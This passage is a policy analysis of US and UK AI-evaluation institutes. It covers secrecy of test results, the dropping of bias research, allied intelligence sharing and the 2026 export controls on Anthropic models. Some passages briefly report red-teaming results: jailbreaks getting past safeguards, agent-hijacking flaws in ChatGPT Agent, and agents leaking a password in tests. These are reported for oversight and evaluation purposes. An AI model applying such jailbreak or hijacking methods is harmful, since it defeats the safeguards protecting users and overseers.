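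On 30 October the government sent Protect Democracy a list of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny, whose blog post *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security; another law that requires secrecy; internal deliberation and legal advice |
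| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security; another law that requires secrecy; confidential business information |

The list shows that the framework is only seven pages long. The first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving who could have early access before they had settled the rules. The messages refer to a covered model, which suggests that at least one model had already been designated or that officials were treating one as if it had been.

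The government pointed to the May draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and Gold Eagle. It is odd for the only such record to be a draft order that Trump had not yet signed. Protect Democracy did not sue the NSA or the defence department, which may hold other legal advice.

The court's ruling is hard to predict. The internal-deliberation exemption does not normally protect a final policy, and officials had called the framework complete and gone through it with companies. But the exemption also covers some communications with the president. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington refused to apply that protection to a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated it widely. That directive was not classified, however, and judges usually defer to the government on national security.

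The government's claim that the framework is classified has weaknesses. A White House official had implied in August that at least some of the information was unclassified. In its refusal letter, the government warned of "grave damage to national security", which doesn't match the standard definition of either Secret or Top Secret, though that may be careless drafting. If the framework is classified, the people at AI companies who read it presumably needed clearances.

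### The case for secrecy

Some results would help attackers directly, such as graded answers about weapon design or a list of unrepaired flaws in a government network. Few critics want either published. Hickok's mostly hostile article, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), accepts that classifying the NSA's benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect.

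The argument is much weaker for overall scores. An attacker who reads that Mythos Preview earned 57% on ExploitBench doesn't learn how to build an attack, and cannot get the unfiltered version that CAISI tested. The GLM-5.2 report would be more useful to a criminal. It describes a free model that has roughly the hacking skill of Claude Opus 4.6 and refused none of ten attack-building tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. If fear of helping attackers had decided what CAISI could publish, these reports should have been the first it withheld.

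There is still a good reason to publish them. Criminals can find out for themselves that a free model will help them, and companies can prepare if they know what tools attackers have.

Secrecy also keeps test questions out of training data. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI measured it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test it had built, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language. This is good evidence for keeping questions secret, but it doesn't justify withholding scores, and CAISI published its scores.

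Developers' trade secrets are harder to deal with. A report could reveal a company's plans to competitors or show users where its safeguards are weak. An institute that publishes too freely may lose access to developers' models, and both the government and the public would then know less.

The British institute has published named results for years and still gets models from the leading American companies, which suggests that this risk is manageable. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from it, but there is no evidence that publication was the cause.

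### The case against

Outsiders can't replicate a test they don't know about, but a public report can be detailed. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gives the settings, computing budgets and type of hardware, states which tests are private, and says it repeated two of Z.ai's own tests to check that it was running the model correctly. Anyone with enough computing power could download GLM-5.2 and rerun the public tests.

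Published figures also let readers notice when results don't match. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while its joint report with the British institute, published less than a week later, gives 24% without explaining the difference. The difference is small, and a change in the setup could easily account for it, but if two tests of an American model were unpublished, nobody outside could notice even a large discrepancy between them.

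CAISI is most open about Chinese open-weight models, but the public needs those results least, because universities and companies can download the models and test them themselves. They normally cannot get GPT-5.5 or Mythos without filters, which CAISI can, so they have no way of producing the results on American models that CAISI has not published.

The lack of regular public reports also means there is no shared baseline. CAISI puts models on a common scale with a simple statistical model, in which the chance that a model completes a task is

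$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. Both are estimated from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the scale in CAISI's charts, a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, so if one model completes a task half the time, a model 400 points better completes it about 91% of the time. A hospital choosing between two American models could use figures like these, together with results on the models' safeguards. Without them, it has to compare the companies' own test results, which often come from different setups.

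The most serious objection is the risk of political use. Every report in a series can be accurate while the choice of subjects gives a misleading picture. CAISI's assessments since 2025 cover the faults of Chinese models in detail and those of American models very little. The reports also cover subjects far from weapons. In its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how often the model's answers matched the Chinese Communist Party's talking points (about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English) and how many people had downloaded the model. These are reasonable things to study, but the results are also useful to a department that promotes American exports. When the Kimi K3 report came out, Lutnick cited it as evidence that the United States was still ahead.

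When findings are not published, the public cannot tell whether officials acted on them. After the Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models in June, a short public summary of any CAISI test results might have shown whether the evidence supported the decision. Without one, Anthropic's critics and defenders had little evidence to argue from.

Hickok compares the secret reviews with drug approval and vehicle safety regulation, where agencies publish criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. The comparison is fair on accountability, but drug trials seldom produce results that would help a foreign intelligence service. She also points out that EO 14409 doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress. TNW adds that the secrecy is harder to defend while AI incidents keep happening in public.

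### Middle courses

Delaying publication would solve much of the trade-secret problem. An institute could finish its test before release, tell the developer what to fix, and publish once the model was on sale. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about a month after the model's release. It finished the work on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Computer security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. A similar limit would suit most results from hacking tests, as long as the institute set the date in advance so that officials couldn't postpone an awkward report indefinitely. Delay would not make weapon designs safer to publish.

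An institute could publish a summary of sensitive findings that leaves out the dangerous parts. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 already works a little like this. It measures how often the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so the published scores don't help someone planning a poisoning tell good advice from bad. The drawback is that a confident but wrong answer counts against the model as much as a useful one.

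Readers of a summary also depend on the honesty of whoever decides what to leave out. FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government told Protect Democracy that none of the 60 pages contained any such part. This claim is more plausible for a list of trusted partners than for an entire seven-page set of rules for a voluntary programme.

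Another option is to publish the method and withhold the questions. NIST moved further in this direction in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as supplying exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, which means every developer can face the same unseen test. Scale AI did something similar with DualChem. Withholding only the questions is probably the best arrangement for most unclassified tests. It has few drawbacks and deals with the leaking of questions, although readers still have to trust that the questions are good.

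Outside reviewers with security clearances could check that for classified tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be more independent than the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has suggested. It has cleared staff and regularly publishes unclassified versions of classified reports. Hickok notes that EO 14409 gives the GAO no role. Its auditors would need help from AI specialists to judge a benchmark, but they could easily establish simpler facts, such as how many models the NSA had reviewed, whether it applied the same threshold to every company, and whether anyone had told CAISI to drop a report.

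## The removal of bias, fairness and societal harm from the remit

In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped bias and fairness from the subjects they wanted their AI safety institutes to study. Neither institute had done much work on either subject, so the change affected their official remits more than their daily work.

In this dispute, fairness researchers usually use "bias" to mean that a system treats groups of people differently without good reason, for example by giving the same CV a lower score when it has a woman's name on it. Officials in the Trump administration usually mean that a chatbot leans to the political left. In 2025 the American government lost interest in unfair treatment of groups and became much more interested in political bias.

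### What the institutes were supposed to study

When Britain founded its institute in November 2023, "societal impacts" was one of four priorities for testing. The science department's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), lists these as psychological impacts, privacy harms, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs, damage to democracy and trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination. The institute would do some of this testing after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. It might also build tools to search training data for bias. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised work on all risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control.

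The plan had already narrowed by the following February. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts. But he now described that work as studying how talking to AI systems affects people and which tasks they use the systems for, and did not mention bias or discrimination. He also reported that Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic fairness whom he had announced as a research director in October, would instead collaborate with the institute in other ways.

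The institute published a little on bias that month, including an early case study of image generators that drew mostly non-white faces when asked for a poor white person. But the move from discrimination towards psychology had already begun under a Conservative government, a year before the renaming and before either Labour or Trump came to power.

The American promise was weaker from the start. In its 2024 memorandum, the White House wanted unclassified testing to cover privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression, and the safety of individuals and groups, but only "as appropriate". The one firm testing requirement, for at least two unreleased models, did not mention any of these subjects. The memorandum also required the institute to write guidance on societal risks, and gave harassment and impersonation as examples.

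Neither of the model assessments the US institute published in late 2024 measured discrimination. The memorandum did not require officials to test for bias.

### Britain passes bias to other bodies

The UK government announced at the Munich conference on 14 February 2025 that the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech was an odd thing to exclude, because the founding paper had not listed it among the things to test. Ministers may have wanted to reassure Washington, where Republicans often called AI safety work a cover for censorship. Vice President JD Vance attacked European governments, including Britain's, over free speech at the conference later that day. His speech came too late to have caused the exclusion, but the complaint was already familiar.

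The announcement excluded only two subjects by name, and did not rule out work on persuasion, privacy or psychological harm. Some early coverage made the exclusion sound broader. Meyer (2025) wrote in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute was no longer watching societal risks at all.

Ten days later, Kyle wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. He said his department was dealing with bias through "initiatives like the Fairness Innovation Challenge" and work on AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system does what its supplier promises. He gave no staff numbers or budget for either.

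The government opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge in October 2023, offering up to £400,000 in total for projects to reduce discrimination in AI systems. The institute's budget is about £66 million a year, roughly 165 times as much. The challenge paid for solutions in particular industries, such as recruitment and health care, rather than for testing the most advanced models.

Regulators do more about bias and discrimination. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, but its budget in the mid-2020s was only about £17 million a year, and most of its work has nothing to do with AI. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, is larger. In 2024 it reported on audits of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that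 others guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names.

Those audits are a good example of bias work by a body with legal powers, which the institute lacks. But the regulator was examining products that employers were already using. Neither regulator is publicly known to have agreements with AI companies to test frontier models before release, so Kyle's answer is reasonable for a recruitment tool but poor for a new general-purpose model.

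Kyle's letter is also out of date on who should handle bias, because the government has since abolished the department he said was handling it.

### The American partner agreement

The US institute worked with a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and non-profits, whose members sign a cooperative research agreement. In March 2025 NIST sent members a new version of the agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a WIRED article, describes the changes. B&T's *Trump Wants America First AI* adds that earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality.

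| Deleted | Added |
|---|---|
| "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members | A request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" |
| Developing tools to authenticate content and track where it came from | Developing testing tools "to expand America's global AI position", for one working group |
| Labelling synthetic content | |

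NIST deleted "AI safety", the institute's own subject, from a list of skills along with "AI fairness", while the institute still had "Safety" in its name. A preference for security over social questions therefore doesn't fully explain the change.

Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a non-profit in the consortium, said the changes came "pretty much" straight from the White House and that rewriting the plan "was necessary to continue to exist". She didn't work at NIST, but her explanation fits the circumstances, as the administration had been preparing a month earlier to dismiss many of the institute's staff. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) explains that most of them were still on probation because the institute was so new.

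The new wording's effect on research is harder to judge, and EMEA Tribune says it was uncertain at the time. A university group already studying bias could continue with its own money, but a group that wanted NIST's help had good reason to call the work something else.

The June 2025 mandate's focus on "demonstrable" risks doesn't exclude discrimination, which is easier to demonstrate than most weapons risks. A tester can send a model a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and count how often the scores differ, but nobody can ethically test whether a chatbot helps a terrorist make nerve gas. The mandate's examples, none of which were social harms, were a clearer sign to staff of what the department wanted.

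### The revision of NIST's risk framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide that companies use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. It describes trustworthy AI as, among other things, "fair with their harmful biases managed". In July 2025 the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the copy of the plan in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

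"Bias" and "fairness" are not on that list, so NIST could delete the passage that asks companies to prioritise workforce diversity and keep the one that asks them to test their systems for bias. A more cautious editor might count any mention of unequal treatment as diversity, equity and inclusion, and delete both passages.

NIST says on its website that it is revising the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), but the 2023 text is still there, including its passages on harmful bias. The framework's page shows that NIST has also kept building on it, publishing plans in April 2026 for a supplement for operators of critical infrastructure. The instruction has therefore had less visible effect on the framework than the partner agreement had on the consortium.

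In May 2026 NIST changed the consortium again, dropping "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and creating six task groups within it. One supports NIST's research on the risks and impacts of AI. Another, the Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) group, works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

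NIST put misinformation on BENGAL's list while under instructions to delete the subject from its general risk guide. Analysts who rely on a model that repeats false claims could mislead a president, so the intelligence agencies have an interest in this work. But there is no sign that BENGAL will study whether a model treats women or black applicants unfairly.

### Political bias as a purchasing rule

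On 23 July 2025, the same day as the Action Plan, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025).

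The White House (2025) complained in the order about a model that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. Most researchers would also define that as unequal treatment. The order's other concerns are more plainly political, such as a model's answer about "misgendering" someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

The administration said it should be hesitant to regulate what private companies sell to the public, so it set terms for what the government buys. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued detailed rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Any new federal contract for a language model has to include terms on the two unbiased AI principles. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) applied the rules to the department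 and the National Nuclear Security Administration.

The Action Plan gave CAISI a role in assessing political bias only for foreign models. CAISI was to study whether Chinese systems followed Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and publish the results where appropriate. Assessing the politics of American models is therefore left to contracting officers rather than to CAISI, which has the government's best AI testers.

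The Brennan Center (2025) argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies could lose contracts if their models did not match an agency's idea of the truth. That worry is fair, because an official's opinion of what counts as neutral is much harder to challenge than a published test with fixed questions, which would at least let a company see how the government had judged its model and object to a bad question.

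### What the institutes stopped doing

Neither institute published much on bias before 2025, so there was little work to stop. The table lists the British institute's main publications on societal subjects, excluding papers by grant holders and work in which bias was a minor point.

| Subject | Before the change of February 2025 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Case study, February 2024 | None |
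| Human-like behaviour | Survey on whether AI should act like a person, September 2024 | RealityTest, June 2026 |
| Political persuasion | None | Study in *Science*, December 2025 |
| Emotional reliance | None | Survey in the Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 |
| Fraud | None | Test of 14 models, February 2026 |

By this rough count, the institute published two societal studies in its first fifteen months and four in the next twenty-two. The number of bias studies fell from one to none. These numbers are too small to prove much, and some of the later work must have begun before the announcement, since large studies take time. But the numbers are inconsistent with early reports that the institute was giving up on societal risks altogether.

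The persuasion study is the most substantial of these. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Extra training for persuasion made some models as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These findings matter to a ministry worried about foreign propaganda and to anyone concerned about ordinary election campaigns.

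The survey on emotional reliance found that about a third of participants had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and around 4% did so every day. This reliance involves no hostile state or criminal, but it is the sort of psychological impact that the 2023 founding paper covered, and research on it continued after the institute changed its name.

Fraud, by contrast, went from being treated as a social problem to being treated as a security one. The 2024 American memorandum had put impersonation under "societal risks". In Britain, the criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office now handles it.

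The US institute, which had previously published no tests of political slant, published at least two in 2025, in its reports on DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking. It still has not published a test of whether any model, American or Chinese, discriminates between groups of people.

Removing these subjects from the remit mostly meant losing work that the institutes might have done. Anyone with ordinary access can test a released chatbot for bias, but a tester needs an agreement with the developer to do so before release, or to combine the results with the developer's own data on how people use the model. The British institute was unusually well placed to do this, and its founding paper had proposed it. No other public body in Britain or the United States is publicly known to have taken on this work.

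### The case against the cuts

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly excluded bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed and that inaction could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for those harms. Meyer had asked the government who would monitor bias instead and had received no answer when his article came out, though Kyle's letter later gave a partial one.

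Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The Dutch case was presumably the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. This is strong evidence that biased software can ruin lives, but weaker evidence for keeping bias in the institute's remit, because the Dutch system was far simpler than a frontier model and a body that tests chatbots before release would never have tested it. The argument for keeping bias in the remit gets stronger as governments replace such systems with general-purpose models, since a fault in one model could then affect many services.

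Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, told the same newspaper that if the government ignored the data used to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms. He called security and transparency "mutually reinforcing".

AI Now's criticism is sometimes grouped with objections to the removal of bias, but its statement doesn't mention bias. Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to the approval of unsafe systems for military use. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. Her objection is to inadequate security work, and it would still apply if ministers restored bias to the remit.

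### The case for a narrower remit

The best argument for the cuts is that only governments can test models for some risks. The institute's 2023 founding paper made the same point, saying that national security tests need "very sensitive knowledge". It also said the institute should concentrate on research that others couldn't or wouldn't do. Universities can study bias in released models and publish everything they find, but they can't check a model's nuclear physics against real weapon designs. An institute with a fixed number of staff therefore loses more by moving a person from weapons to fairness than by doing the reverse.

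This argument is stronger for smaller institutes. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) put its team at "two dozen researchers", and at that size every extra subject takes people away from the others. It now has over 100 technical staff and could assign a small group to discrimination. The argument is much stronger for the American institute, which has about $10 million a year.

Fairness testing also involves choices that a technical institute may not want to make. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which borrowers will default. In group A, 20 of 100 people will default, and in group B, 40 of 100. The model flags 20 people in group A, of whom 16 will default, and 40 in group B, of whom 32 will. In both groups, 80% of the people flagged will default, and the model catches 80% of defaulters. But it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 people in group A who will repay (5%) and 8 of the 60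 in group B (13%).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this is unavoidable. If *p* is the share of a group who default, PPV the share of flagged people who would default, and FNR the share of defaulters whom the model misses, then the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

When *p* differs between the groups, an imperfect model that catches some defaulters cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR for every group. Deciding which kind of equality matters most is political, but an institute can publish all three rates and leave that decision to ministers, regulators or the bank's customers.

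A third defence is that narrower institutes have broader support. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed the US institute's survival under a new name. He saw bipartisan support in the "continuation of the Institute's core mission", and listed security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from domestic and foreign models, but not bias. The implied bargain is that the institute keeps its weapons tests and gives up a subject that would have made it a target. Because the institute nearly lost its staff in February 2025, this seems to me a stronger defence than the claim that others are doing the work.

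### Did the security ties cause the cuts?

Before 2025, the institutes could work with security agencies and keep bias in their remit without much difficulty, which suggests that this work did not force them to drop it. The director of GCHQ was advising the British taskforce two months before the founding paper listed discrimination among the subjects for testing. The 2024 American memorandum assigned classified tests to the NSA and the Energy Department in the same section that mentioned bias.

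NIST has used security agencies' data to study discrimination. In 2019, during Trump's first term, it tested 189 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Many of the algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Border officials and the police need to know this, since a false match can let in an impostor or get an innocent person jailed. Without the agencies' photographs, the study would have been much smaller.

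Politics explains the American cuts better. In January 2025 Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the partner agreement used similar language two months later. The pressure probably did not start in the Commerce Department. Fortune (2025) reported that Howard Lutnick had strongly praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing, three weeks before the planned dismissals became public. In the department's June statement he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship, which hardly suggests that security agencies had asked for less work on fairness.

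The British case is less clear, and no public document settles it. Meyer thought the government was aligning itself with Trump. The timing supports him, because Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit that week. But a year earlier Hogarth had already left bias out of his description of the societal work, and ministers had their own reasons to prefer subjects that sounded urgent and uncontroversial. They may have thought the American mood made it a good time to announce a change they already wanted.

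Security work made the cuts easier to carry out. Axios listed innovation, national security and competition as the drivers of White House thinking on AI, so an institute at risk of closure could emphasise its weapons-related tests and hope to survive. UK ministers could present the narrower remit as more serious.

The security ties may matter more from now on. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* argues that a national security lens affects research agendas as well as governance. This is plausible, because an institute tends to study what its partners ask about. The named members of the TRAINS Taskforce include no agency that enforces civil rights law. A future president could put discrimination back in the mandate with one sentence, but the institute's staff would probably still spend most of their time on hacking unless an agency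 with some influence also wanted research on discrimination.

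## Allied intelligence channels and open cooperation among institutes

Governments share what they learn about dangerous AI models with other countries through an open channel, the International Network, and a closed one, the Five Eyes alliance. In the Network, AI institutes compare methods and publish what they agree on. The Five Eyes countries, which are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, exchange intelligence. All of them except New Zealand also belong to the Network. In 2026 the American government decided several times how much even its closest ally could see, and the Network had no public part in those decisions.

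### The International Network

The US institute convened the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They usually meet alongside an AI conference or summit, and they have no joint power to make a company hand over a model.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but both are also consistent with the old name. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasised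 the removal of "safety" in its headline. Politics is a more likely explanation, since Britain and the United States had both dropped the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year.

The duller name may have helped the group survive. The American administration dislikes talk of AI safety and the European Commission enforces an AI law, but they can still agree on how to count a model's wrong answers.

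In February 2026 the members published their first points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty and consider different languages. They left open what evaluators should share. Canada's institute later argued for as much transparency as possible, except for things like jailbreak details and sensitive data on weapons or hacking, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

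The Network finished its first guide when it met in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how an outside evaluator can choose an existing test, bring out a model's best performance and look for faults in the results. Its advice is sound, including its warning that evaluators should check automatic graders against human judgement. But the guide excludes red-teaming, AI agents, tests of a model's tendency to misbehave and studies of how much a model helps a person, which together make up most of what the security agencies want to know about.

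### A joint test in nine languages

The Network's largest joint test, in July 2025, shows what institutes can do together without using secret information. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on hacking.

For Singapore's half of the exercise, the institutes took tasks mostly from public benchmarks, translated them into eight languages besides English and gave them to two AI agents with simulated tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password. A safe agent leaves that tweet out or asks the user what to do. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation.

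The agents did badly, passing about 40% of the English tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The best result in any language was about 57% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller one. The agents were slightly safer in English overall, though not in every category. Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with human graders on roughly 23% and 28% of tasks, mostly because they were too lenient. Checking the results required people who could read Telugu, Kiswahili and Korean, whom a weapons laboratory can't easily supply.

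In the hacking half of the tests, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on public challenges. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. Faults in the simulated computers turned up in 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may be too low. Several other institutes helped read the transcripts, giving them more readers than most classified tests get.

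The report identifies the models only by letters because its aim was to improve methods, so readers cannot use it to decide which product to trust. The listed participants do not include the United States, which had worked with Britain and Singapore on the Network's first joint test in 2024.

Members also work in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents leaked data during 12 routine office tasks, such as taking on a new employee. This work is useful and independent of the intelligence alliance, but neither country can learn from it whether an unreleased American model can break into its power stations.

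### How secrets travel among the Five Eyes

The allied intelligence channel began with the UKUSA Agreement of March 1946, in which Britain and the United States agreed to share their signals intelligence. Under its terms, they exchange everything, including intercepted messages and codebreaking methods, unless both agree to an exception. Neither may deal with a third country on these matters without the other's consent. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade. Britain and the United States published the early texts in 2010.

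The agency that writes a report decides who may read it. An American report marked NOFORN may not go to any foreigner, including a British one. Another marking allows release to all five countries, or only to named ones. The receiving agency normally needs the writing agency's permission to pass the report on. The NCSC would therefore normally need the NSA's permission to forward one of its findings to Tokyo, a British bank or perhaps even the British AI institute, which would also need cleared staff.

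The five governments have published no separate rules for findings about AI models, but the ordinary procedure suggests what would happen. Suppose the NSA discovers that a model can defeat a widely used type of firewall. It classifies the finding, decides which countries may see it and sends it to GCHQ. Experts at the NCSC read it and decide whether to warn British organisations. If a warning is needed, the two agencies agree on a version that tells people what to fix without explaining the attack. A hospital in Leeds that receives this version may never learn that an AI model was involved.

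Nuclear findings can be shared under a separate 1958 treaty, which allows the United States to share information on nuclear weapon design with Britain. The other three Five Eyes members have no equivalent. The NNSA could therefore lawfully discuss a chatbot's bomb-making advice with British warhead designers, but not with Australian officials on the same terms. Whether it has had such discussions with Britain is not public.

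### Tests that the British and American institutes ran together

The British and American institutes' joint evaluations fall between allied intelligence channels and open cooperation. They depend on confidential access to companies' models, which the rest of the Network doesn't share, but they end in a public report. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to develop common methods and exchange staff.

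Later that year, each institute ran its own tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release and compared them with earlier models. The institutes then published their findings together. The American team used publicly known jailbreaks to get past the Claude model's safeguards in most cases. It also gave o1 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%. Three of the challenges o1 solved were cryptography puzzles that no other model had solved. Puzzle-writers plant the weaknesses in such challenges, so solving them fell well short of finding new flaws in real encryption, which AI models did within two years.

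When two institutes run separate tests, a mistake in one team's software probably won't appear in the other's. Separate testing also lets each institute keep some questions private.

In 2025 the institutes turned to safeguards. OpenAI reported in September that the American institute had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Because the two institutes divided the work, they got more done but checked less of each other's results.

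They published a joint report again in July 2026, which found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking. By then the two governments had fallen out over access to American models.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched only days before. The department directed the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement, quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

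The Commerce Department used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence, without changing the published rules or asking for comment. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply such controls to AI models and access to them.

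Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it.

There are two accounts of why the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, and according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it suggested this was only a narrow jailbreak. According to Reuters, which obtained the letter, Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (relayed by Kim, 2026, in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'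 Over Concerns of Misuse*). Both accounts can be true, since foreign intelligence officials could use a jailbreak to exploit the models.

SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that the order explicitly covered citizens of allied countries. British civil servants did not have to lose access, because the department could have licensed a named institute in an allied government within days if it had wanted to. A blanket ban is quicker to write than a list of exceptions, and spies can open accounts in London, but neither reason ruled out such a licence.

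Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" (Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). About two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply some trusted American companies again, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports.

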